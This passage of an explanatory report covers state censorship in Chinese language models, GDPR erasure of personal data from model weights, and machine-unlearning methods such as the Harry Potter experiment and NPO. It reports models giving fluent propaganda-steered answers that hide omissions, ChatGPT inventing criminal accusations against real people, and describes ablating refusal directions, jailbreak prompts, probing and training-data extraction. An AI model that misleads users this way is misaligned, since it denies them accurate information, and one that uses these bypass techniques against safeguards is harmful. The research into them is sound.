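If the routing depends on a direction in the activations, subtracting that direction should let the model state the facts. Frank tried this on four models, using the average difference between activations on sensitive and ordinary questions as the direction. According to the paper's summary, three of the four then gave accurate answers, while the fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, substituted wrong events or dates in 72 percent of its responses.

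The detailed results support the first claim only weakly. Frank pooled answers from the three successful models, and human coders judged 32 from before the change and 32 from after it. Accurate answers rose from 15 to 17, and evasive ones fell from six to four. Differences that small could easily be chance. Also, one of the three models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, had no Chinese censorship to remove.

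The effect was much larger in Qwen3-8B, and destructive. The model replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor and the Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Of 96 answers, 39 percent described the wrong event, 20 percent gave the wrong date, 14 percent lost the subject altogether, and only 1 percent were accurate.

Frank concludes that in this model the direction carries factual knowledge as well as the instruction to censor. But some of the invented history may be damage caused by the strength of the intervention. The projection formula sets the reading along a direction to exactly zero. Frank's version multiplies the subtracted amount by a factor of between 2 and 20, which reverses the sign of the reading. With a factor of 8, a reading of 3 becomes −21. Such damage probably doesn't explain all of the invented history, because when Frank subtracted a different direction from the same model, one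 associated with refusing harmful requests, none of the 48 answers described a wrong event.

The result also depends heavily on the questions used to find the direction. A direction that Frank derived from Tiananmen questions ended Qwen3-8B's refusals on Tiananmen. One derived from eight subjects lowered its refusals on a wider set of questions only from 23.6 to about 18.4 percent. The model may have no single "politically sensitive" direction that controls everything it censors.

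A follow-up, Frank's *How Alignment Routes* (2026), looks for the attention heads that do the routing. Attention heads are the components of each layer that carry information from one fragment of the text to another. In Qwen3-8B, one head stood out among ten candidates. Swapping its activations between harmless and sensitive questions shifted the model's leaning between the two kinds of response by about 1 percent or less. Switching it off weakened five of six later heads that push towards refusal.

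Single heads seem to have little effect on what a model writes. Frank tested Phi-4-mini on harmful requests, and human raters found that it still refused 32 times out of 33 after an intervention on the equivalent head. It took an intervention on ten heads in several layers to reduce this to eight refusals. Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found candidate heads in all of them, but didn't run the full set of tests on those. Both papers are preprints by a single author, who personally paid for the follow-up, and most of the detailed tests used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

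### Approved accounts in place of refusals

Frank also asked each of the nine models 16 pointed political questions in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then rated the answers for narrative steering, from 1 for a neutral account to 5 for pure government talking points. Alibaba's Qwen models span three generations:

| Model | Released | Refused | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
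| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank's summary describes refusals falling from 25 percent to zero while steering rose to its maximum. That is true from the second generation to the third, but the first generation had refused only once, and the second generation's four refusals out of 16 are too few to establish a trend. Frank's separate screen of 46 models shows how small samples can mislead. With eight questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor Chinese subjects more than comparable Western ones by 88 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 9 points with 32 questions.

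The steering scores also have a problem, because Gemini, which assigned them, tends to flag political slant where people don't. In another part of the study it labelled 43 answers as evasive, and a human rater agreed on 14 of them. The contrast between subjects is more convincing than the exact scores, because Gemini gave the same models about 1 on parallel questions about Western history, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University.

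Human reviewers also found heavy steering, judging 94 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Chinese to be propaganda, and 78 percent of those from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The small model is one of the six in which Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship, but they tested it in English and counted only stock answers and refusals. Whether a model appears censored can therefore depend on the test language and the definition of censorship. A later preprint, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), found a similar difference between languages in four Chinese models. They deflected in 23 percent of their answers to political requests in Chinese, for example by pointing the user to official channels, and in 2 percent in English.

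Alex Colville of China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, relates narrative steering to "information guidance", a policy the Chinese state adopted after the 1989 massacre. Under this policy, officials promote preferred accounts of events as well as deleting unwanted ones. In early 2026 Colville asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation and got a wholly positive answer, although Pew Research Center polling shows mostly negative views.

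Colville also prompted the model to list the rules it was following. It listed staying positive about China and avoiding criticism, and staying neutral about the United States, Kenya and Belgium. The prompt had told the model that it had such rules, so it may have made up the list, but that wouldn't easily explain why the rules differed by country.

Steering is harder to notice than refusal because the user gets a fluent answer with no sign that anything is missing. It is also weaker evidence of what the model knows, since a refusal at least shows that the model recognised the subject.

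### How much true information remains

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. They generated 960 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese models censor, put each to Qwen3-32B five times, and kept those with the least accurate answers. They set ten aside for tuning their methods, which left 90 test questions. For each one, they compiled a list of facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1 mini, an American model, and had a second model check the facts. For a question about why police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the list included the fact that he had helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. The lists contained more than 1,500 facts in all.

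The censored models revealed many of the listed facts even without special effort to extract them. A single answer from Qwen3-32B contained 45 percent of the facts on average, though 37 percent of its answers also contradicted at least one. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave 14 percent.

Casademunt and colleagues then tried to get the models to state more of the facts. Some methods changed only how they presented the question. Others changed the model's activations or trained it further on examples of honesty unrelated to China. The table shows the share of facts that each model stated correctly more often than it contradicted, over ten answers to each question.

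| Model | Asked normally | With the most productive method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | not applicable |

The examples of honesty contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the missing facts must have been in the models' weights already. Researchers test unlearning in the same way, by checking whether the removed knowledge can be recovered, and here it clearly could be. Even ordinary chat examples made the answers somewhat more truthful, although the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B are also far larger than most of Frank's models, so these results aren't peculiar to small models.

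One of the methods removed refusal but not steering. Casademunt and colleagues tested published versions of the two smaller models from which other developers had removed the general direction for refusal. Qwen3-VL-8B then refused less than 1 percent of the time, down from 18 percent, but it often answered falsely instead. The share of its answers that contradicted a known fact rose from 45 to 58 percent.

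The models were also fairly good at recognising their own false answers. When Casademunt and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B its earlier answers as if another model had written them, it marked 81 percent of the untruthful ones as false and wrongly marked 8 percent of the truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy was 86.3 percent, where guessing would score 50. GPT-4.1 mini reached 91.8 percent on the same answers. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 83.2 percent, against 96.3 for GPT-4.1 mini. But Qwen3-VL-8B did worse than guessing when asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate. These scores are probably a little high, because Casademunt and colleagues left out answers that were hard to classify.

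Probes gave a similar result. Casademunt and colleagues trained them on unrelated statements, such as one about the blue whale, which avoids the problem Frank identified. The probes still distinguished true from false answers about China, with a balanced accuracy of 71 percent in the larger model and 83 percent in the smaller.

There are reasons for some caution about the amounts. The selection favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it always refused, so the results may not hold for the most strictly forbidden subjects. Software compiled the facts and graded the answers, although checking whether an answer mentions a given fact is easier than judging its political slant. A model might also guess some of the facts, such as that the police detained protesters after a crackdown. No method stopped the false answers completely. The facts that never appeared might be missing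 from the weights, or the methods might have failed to elicit them.

### When anyone can change the weights

A company that runs its model as a web service can manage this leftover knowledge by putting filters around the model and correcting the model when the filters miss something.

An open-weight model loses those protections when someone downloads it. Fine-tuning then appeals to a censor because the restriction stays in the weights, as it did with R1. But anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it again. The American search company Perplexity did this with R1 in early 2025, using 40,000 prompts on about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through the resulting model, R1-1776, and found no stock answers or refusals.

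Perplexity's training covered the censored topics directly, so it may have taught the model facts that R1 lacked, but R1 apparently didn't lack many. Naseh and colleagues got the original R1 to answer almost 98 percent of the prompts fully without changing its weights. When they had GPT-4.1 compare the two models' answers for accuracy, it chose the original R1's in 58 percent of cases.

A government that wanted a published model to withhold facts no matter who uses it would therefore need more than this kind of training. The companies trained these models to pass tests of what they say, and there is no sign that any of them tried to remove the facts. These models are evidence of how much knowledge survives ordinary compliance training, but not of how much would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

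## The right to erasure: removing one person from a trained model

European data-protection law comes closer than China's standard to demanding removal. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require a company to erase their personal data, not just hide it from customers. But regulators disagree about whether a language model contains personal data, and when people complained about ChatGPT's output about them, OpenAI relied heavily on blocking their names. Retraining a model without a person's records removes them from its training data, but the model may still infer some of the same facts from other people's text.

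### What the law asks for

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have a company correct inaccurate data about them and fill in incomplete data. Article 17 gives them the right to have their data erased without undue delay if, for example, the company no longer needs it, used it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after they object. They can also seek erasure by withdrawing consent. A company can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or a legal claim, so a minister trying to erase a well-reported scandal has a weaker case than a private person.

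Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) note in *Forget Me Not?* that legislators wrote privacy laws with databases in mind. As Kolpakov puts it in *The AI right to unlearn*, a model can't "delete row 42".

Finding everything a person has asked a company to erase is also hard, because the law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A page can therefore contain someone's personal data without containing their name. Article 17 also requires a company that has made data public to take reasonable steps to tell others processing it about the erasure request. The developer of an open-weight model could announce such a request but couldn't change the copies people had already downloaded.

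### Whether weights contain personal data

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, give a standard definition. A string of text s, with a length of N fragments, is extractable from a model h if some prompt c makes it the most probable continuation of that length:

s = argmax h(s′ | c), over all strings s′ of length N

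The address alice@wonderland.com is extractable from a model if the prompt "Their email address is" makes the model more likely to write it than any other string of that length. Under this definition, a prompt that contained the address and asked the model to repeat it would also count. A common test avoids this problem by giving the model only the first part of a passage from its training data and checking whether it writes the rest exactly. By 2020, researchers had recovered about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

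Some memorisation may be unavoidable. Neel and Chang describe theoretical work showing that a model trained on a dataset with many rare cases sometimes has to memorise individual examples to be accurate, because it has few similar ones to learn from. Most private individuals are rare cases in this sense.

In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody can isolate a record there. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set and that queries would produce such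 data, intentionally or not. Regulators have to decide case by case, considering every means of obtaining the data that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to answer questions about particular people from its training data can't be anonymous.

Five months earlier, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, had reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts from the way a model splits text into fragments, so that "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training teaches the model that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about any particular Mia Müller. The paper contrasts these fragments with things that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, each of which points to a particular person.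 It also argues that nobody is reasonably likely to extract training text, because doing so takes expertise and access to the original data, and may be illegal.

If Hamburg is right, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully, although the training itself would still have to comply with the GDPR. The paper also argues for leaving the model alone on practical grounds, because nobody can adjust specific parameters without putting the whole model at risk. It cites Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment, but this is a weak example because the researchers deliberately turned a feature up very far.

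The argument from fragments is insufficient, because single letters don't refer to anyone either, yet people can write a medical record with them. The deciding question is whether the weights make a true address likely to follow a particular name. Hamburg's argument about extraction is better because it depends on evidence, but it is weak when a model gives someone's details in answer to an ordinary question. People can also recognise their own phone number in an answer without seeing the training data. Hamburg is right, though, that a correct answer doesn't prove memorisation, since a model can guess.

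*Language models with and without personal data*, by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, so the test is whether an application's users are reasonably likely to type that prompt. On this view, the same weights could contain personal data in a general chatbot but not in a program that only sorts invoices.

Hamburg now seems to be in the minority. National authorities must take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion. Germany's federal commissioner said in a press release (BfDI, 2025) that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data, both word for word and in meaning, and opened a consultation on what to do about it. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) also concludes that the GDPR continues to apply to a model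 after training if it has memorised data about identifiable people. The Court of Justice hadn't ruled on the question when Hamburg published its paper.

### What a regulator can order

The EDPB's opinion allows a regulator to fine a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase that data from the dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider the amount of data, the risk to the people concerned, the technical and financial feasibility, and whether retraining would solve the problem. Those criteria would make it hard to justify deleting a large model because of one person's address.

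The opinion also suggests that a company could let people report memorised data, then reproduce the problem and assess unlearning techniques to fix it. It lists output filters too, along with techniques that "remove or suppress" personal data after training. But these are extra measures that a company can point to when it argues that its interest in using the data outweighs people's privacy. The EDPB warns against confusing them with what the law already requires, so the list doesn't establish that a filter satisfies Article 17.

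The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that information would no longer count as personal data for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person. That could have taken many models outside the GDPR, at least for companies that only run them. The member states resisted, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that on 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data.

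The member states' text instead adds an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes or similar substitutes replace names. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the article follows a Court of Justice ruling that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another that cannot realistically identify anyone. If courts applied that idea to weights, a developer holding the training data might have to answer erasure requests while a customer running the same model did not.

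The member states also want to let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that people would keep a right to object. The Austrian privacy group noyb counters in *AI* (2026) that this right applies anyway, and that the proposed text would make nearly any use of personal data for AI lawful. If the change passes, fewer people will be able to demand erasure on the ground that a company trained its model unlawfully, and more will have to rely on an objection. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the member states only after that.

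### Two copyright rulings

Courts have faced the similar question of whether a model's weights contain a copy of a song or a photograph. In November 2025, two courts gave different answers within a week of each other.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT produced large parts of the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as probabilities spread over the parameters. It largely upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. Under that reasoning, filtering the output wouldn't be enough, because the copy inside the model is also unlawful. The judgment was not final when issued.

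Getty Images argued in the High Court in London that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy, which Stability had imported into Britain. The judge disagreed because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, but she later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point. Getty had earlier dropped a separate claim about the pictures the model generated because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, which was what Getty would have asked the court to order.

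The two cases differed in their facts as well as in the law. In Munich the model had reproduced the lyrics nearly word for word, while the London judge found that the model stored no photographs. Neither court decided how to treat personal data. A developer can check whether a model reproduces the particular wording or image that copyright protects, but the GDPR protects facts about a person in any wording, so there is no single text to test for.

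### What OpenAI did when people complained

Italy's data-protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service from the country. As one condition for its return, the authority required OpenAI to give people a way to have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. When ChatGPT came back at the end of April, OpenAI told the authority that it couldn't yet correct inaccuracies, so it offered people a procedure for requesting erasure (Article 17 of the GDPR) instead of correction (Article 16).

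In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and not telling people enough about it. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it. The outcome has little bearing on erasure, because the authority didn't order OpenAI to remove anyone's data from a model.

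Two complaints that noyb filed against OpenAI deal with the model more directly. The first, from April 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth that ChatGPT had repeatedly given for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but couldn't block the false date without blocking everything else about the person. The GDPR's right to correction calls for a model that gives the right date and otherwise answers as before.

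The second complaint, from March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, the answer described him as having been convicted of murdering two of his children. It also included accurate details, such as his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI later connected ChatGPT to web search, and the story stopped appearing. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to fine-tune it.

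Erasure doesn't fit Holmen's case very well. Probably no document in the training data accused him of murder. The model seems to have combined a few true facts with a familiar kind of crime story, so the developer has no false record to delete. Deleting the true records might make matters worse, because a model trained on fewer facts about a person may generate more false claims about them.

Some objections did lead to a complete block. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The answers often broke off mid-sentence, which suggests that a separate program was checking the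 text as the model produced it. A model trained to avoid the subject would more likely have produced a polite refusal.

The filters blocked a name for everyone who had it. For a while ChatGPT also refused to write "David Mayer", a name many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and removed the block. Until then, a teacher with a David Mayer in the class couldn't have got ChatGPT to write out the register. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to stop ChatGPT from summarising the page.

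Such a block suppresses true statements about the person who complained along with false ones, so it can't count as a correction. It also misses descriptions that identify Hood without naming him, such as "the mayor who exposed the banknote bribery scandal".

### Retraining without the person

The exact remedy is to delete the person's documents from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, use this model as the ideal. If p* stands for the probabilities that the retrained model gives to possible answers, and pᵤ for those of a model altered by some cheaper method, the aim is to make the distance between them as small as possible:

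minimise D(pᵤ, p*)

To measure this distance directly, a developer would need the retrained model, but the cheaper method is meant to avoid retraining. This is one reason why, as Kolpakov observes, there is no agreed test of successful erasure.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make exact retraining cheaper in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They call it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, and designed it mainly for models that sort things into categories. Take a collection of one million documents:

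1. The developer divides the documents at random into ten shards of 100,000.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, so that a document can affect only one of the ten.
3. It divides each shard into five slices of 20,000 and trains in stages, first on slice one, then on slices one and two, and so on. It saves a copy of the model after each stage.
4. To answer a question, it asks all ten models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.

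If each stage makes one pass through its documents, each model trains on 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 + 80,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 documents, counting repeats. Together, the ten models train on three million, as many as one ordinary model would in three passes through the collection.

Suppose someone asks the developer to erase a document in the fourth slice of shard seven. The other nine models were never trained on it. The developer deletes the document, goes back to the copy of model seven saved after the third stage, and repeats the last two stages. That takes 80,000 + 100,000 = 180,000 readings, or 6 percent of the original three million. The figure is 10 percent for a document in the first slice and 3.3 percent for one in the last, with an average of about 7.3 percent across the slices. The erasure is exact because no part of the new system was trained on the document.

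Sharding saves much less retraining when the person is mentioned in many places. If 20 documents mention someone and are spread at random across the ten shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The developer would have to retrain 8.8 of the ten models on average. It could try to put all of a person's documents in one shard, but most documents mention several people, and the other documents that mention those people would have to go there too.

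Large language models raise further problems. Each of the ten models is trained on only a tenth of the text, and much of a language model's ability comes from the amount of text it is trained on. The developer can choose a category by counting the models' votes, but to write a paragraph, the developer would have to run all ten models and combine their probabilities for every fragment. If each were as large as the original, every answer would take about ten times as much computation. The developer would also have to fine-tune any retrained model again before using it. Storage is a smaller problem. Fifty saved copies of a model as large as Llama 3 405B, at two bytes per parameter, would take up about 40 terabytes. The method doesn't help with existing models, because the developer has to divide the data before training begins.

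A more practical course is to keep a list of valid requests and leave those people's documents out of the next model. Developers replace their models often, so the extra work would mostly be finding the documents. The EDPB also suggests a pause between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. But the old model may stay in use past the GDPR's deadline for responding to a request, which is normally one month, or three in difficult cases. Hutson and colleagues recommend exact methods for requests with legal weight, combined with filters for everyday use.

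### Facts left in other people's text

Retraining removes only the influence of the documents that the developer deletes, and the developer may not find them all. Suppose Anna Berg asks a developer to erase a report of her bankruptcy. The developer deletes every page that contains her name, including the report, and retrains the model. The training data still includes a history of her town, which mentions that the owner of the bakery on Harbour Street went bankrupt in 2019. That sentence is legally her personal data, since local people can tell who the owner was, but a search for her name won't find it. If a user mentions that Anna Berg used to own that bakery, the retrained model can connect her to the bankruptcy.

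The developer could search more widely and delete the town history as well, but it would then be deleting an author's work, and information about everybody else in the town, to remove one sentence. Her brother's blog might discuss the bankruptcy too, and he could object that it is his own story. At some point the exception for freedom of expression is likely to apply, although it will be hard to say where.

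Other facts don't depend on any document about the person. Bogen and colleagues describe how a model can infer a person's likely state of health from what it has learned about similar people, and experiments have tested how far models can piece together facts from scattered evidence. The EDPB counts statistical inferences about a person as personal data, whether or not they are accurate. A developer could therefore pay to retrain its model from scratch without the person's data and still need a filter to block such inferences.

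Erasure can also expose the person who asked for it. Hutson and colleagues cite experiments in which an attacker compared a model's answers before and after unlearning and used the differences to work out whose data the developer had deleted. Anyone who has kept the old version of an open-weight model can make that comparison.

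## Making a model forget Harry Potter: unlearning by fine-tuning

Retraining a model every time someone objects to a document is too expensive, so most researchers have tried to change the finished model instead. In the best-known early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), both at Microsoft, fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to behave as if it had never seen the Harry Potter books. On their own test, almost every trace of the books disappeared. Other researchers then gave the fine-tuned model a Harry Potter quiz, and it did about as well as the original. Later methods score better, but most of the scores measure a model's outputs, which are weak evidence of what is left in its weights.

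### Finding a substitute for each word

Eldan and Russinovich got poor results from the obvious way to make a model forget a book, which is to reverse training so that each word of the book becomes less likely. One reason is that most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Making one name less likely can also just make another more likely. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", Llama 2 gave nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability of "Ron" would raise that of "Hermione".

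Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to know what a model that had never read the books would have predicted at each point. They had no such model, so they combined two techniques to estimate its predictions.

They first trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the books. This copy brought up Harry Potter with little prompting, and would continue "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing else in the prompt came from the books. If the copy assigns a higher probability to a word than the original model does, that word is probably connected with Harry Potter.

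They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive expressions from the books, with a generic replacement for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". They swapped the replacements into the text and recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text.

A language model gives every possible next fragment a score, which it then converts into a probability. Call the original model's score on the altered text s, and the further-trained copy's score on the real text r. The generic prediction is the fragment with the highest value of g:

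g = s − α × max(0, r − s)

Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. The formula heavily penalises any fragment that the copy scores more highly, and leaves the others alone.

The words "Harry Potter studies" could be followed by "magic" or "law". In an example with invented scores, the original model, given a generic name in place of Harry's, might score "magic" at 5 and "law" at 4, because the rest of the passage is still about wizards. The copy, given the real name, scores "magic" at 8.2 and "law" at 2.

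magic: 5 − 5 × (8.2 − 5) = −11

law: 4 − 5 × 0 = 4

"Law" has the highest score, so the model should learn to give it as the answer after "Harry Potter studies". Changing the name alone wouldn't have been enough, since "magic" was still ahead by 5 to 4. The subtraction alone wouldn't have been enough either. If the original model already scored "magic" at 8 after the real name, the copy's 8.2 would be only slightly higher, and the formula would lower the score only to 7.

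Eldan and Russinovich worked out a substitute for each of roughly 3.1 million fragments of text from the books and from some synthetic blog posts and discussions about them. They then fine-tuned the original model on the real text, with the substitutes as the correct answers. They had to make an exception for repeated names, because otherwise a passage in which Harry introduces himself would have taught the model that a boy called Harry says his name is Jon.

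### Results on the original test

Before fine-tuning, the model gave "magic" a 22 percent probability of following "Harry Potter studies". After 120 training steps, that probability was zero to four decimal places, and the most likely next word was "the". When asked who Harry Potter was, the model described him as a British actor, writer and director. It named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends.

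To measure the effect, Eldan and Russinovich wrote 300 prompts that invited the model to reveal something about the books. An answer scored one point if it contained a detail unique to Harry Potter, and a fifth of a point if it had only typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The average score, which they called familiarity, fell from 0.290 to 0.007.

The fine-tuning did little damage to the model's other abilities. Scores on seven standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Eldan and Russinovich say in one place that the fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, meaning one hour on one specialised chip, and in another that it took half an hour on four chips. Meta had used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the model, so the fine-tuning took around a hundred-thousandth of that computing time.

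Eldan and Russinovich found some leaks. When they asked for famous fictional schools, the model named "Hogwarts School for Magic", though it attributed the school to a different series. The model also retained the wizards' insult "Mudblood". They suspected that the training data included plenty about Harry Potter besides the books, such as material on merchandise and the theme park, which their fine-tuning hadn't covered. They published the altered model and invited others to look for more leaks.

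They also doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas. That is a serious limitation for a government. An account of June 1989 consists largely of words such as "students", "square" and "army", and replacing those throughout a model's training examples would affect many other subjects.

Invented answers about Harry Potter harm no one, but a company that used this method to answer a real person's erasure request would be replacing true statements about that person with false ones. Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained about a similar problem.

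### Eight more tests of the same model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) took up the invitation in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They suspected that the familiarity score overstated the method's success, because a model can score highly only by writing Harry Potter terms, which the fine-tuning had taught it to avoid. Even on this measure, they found a drop of 77 percent, smaller than the roughly 98 percent implied by the original figures. The difference may come from the grading, since Lynch and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4, while Eldan and Russinovich checked their final answers by hand.

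Four of the tests tried to raise the familiarity score:

- Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't help much. Both models scored far lower than in English, and the altered one stayed below the original.
- Prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions raised the altered model's score modestly.
- A summary of the series, or the first few lines of the first book, also raised it, although Lynch and colleagues tried to leave the answers out of the summaries.
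- Further training on 8,000 sentences from the first three books brought the altered model close to the original's starting score. Some of that could be new learning, since the sentences came from the books themselves.

The quiz gave stronger evidence against the claim that the model had forgotten. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. The altered model did slightly worse than the original when choosing between two answers and slightly better when writing short answers. In the two-choice version, a model answers with "A" or "B", so it never has to write a word that the fine-tuning taught it to avoid.

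Lynch and colleagues then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to read the correct answer from the activations. On the easier questions, the probes were equally accurate for the altered and original models, and more accurate than the original model's own answers. On harder questions, there was a small gap in probe accuracy between the two models. The information was still in the weights, and the fine-tuning had mostly changed whether the model included it in its answers.

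In one of the last two tests, telling the original Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter lowered its familiarity score, but less than fine-tuning had. The other test showed that fine-tuning had the side effect of lowering familiarity with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. None of the seven standard tests had covered these subjects.

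Other researchers got similar results with less effort. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model correctly answered plain questions in Russian, such as who Dumbledore is. This is consistent with the translation test, since identifying a character is easier than continuing a scene with details from the books. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concluded that removing Harry Potter was harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported.

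### Gradient ascent and why it wrecks a model

Most later research has gone back to the idea of running training backwards, which needs no dictionary and no second model. This is called gradient ascent. If p is the probability that the model gives the text it should forget, ordinary training lowers −log p, and gradient ascent reverses the sign:

loss = log p

This loss has no minimum because log p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero, so training is never finished.

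Gradient ascent also pushes weakly on passages the model has memorised well, and almost at full strength on passages it has already stopped producing. The push on a single fragment's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that fragment. When p is 99 percent, the push is 1 percent of its maximum, and when p has fallen to 1 percent, it is 99 percent. Because other subjects depend on the same weights, the continued pushing soon makes the model write gibberish about everything. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse.

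Their remedy, NPO, adapts the direct preference optimisation that developers use to train chatbots. NPO has no preferred answer, and treats the text to be forgotten as the rejected one:

loss = −(2/β) log σ(−βB)

The symbols σ and β mean the same as before, and B is the natural logarithm of p/p₀, where p₀ is the probability before unlearning began. With β at 0.1, the loss starts at 13.9 and can't fall below zero.

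NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push from each example by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1 and NPO and gradient ascent are identical. Suppose training then makes each fragment of a 20-fragment answer a tenth as likely, so the whole answer is 10⁻²⁰ times as likely as before. Raising that to the power 0.1 gives 0.01, and w is 2 × 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.02. NPO's update for this answer is now about 2 percent the size of gradient ascent's, so most of the training goes to answers the model still gives.

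Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple classifier that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point at a steady rate, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. NPO therefore mostly delays the collapse rather than preventing it. Its gentler updates also seem to weaken forgetting, since *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly.

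Developers usually combine either method with ordinary training on a retain set, the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. They can train the model to answer those examples correctly, or penalise it when its predictions differ from the original model's.

### TOFU: forgetting invented authors

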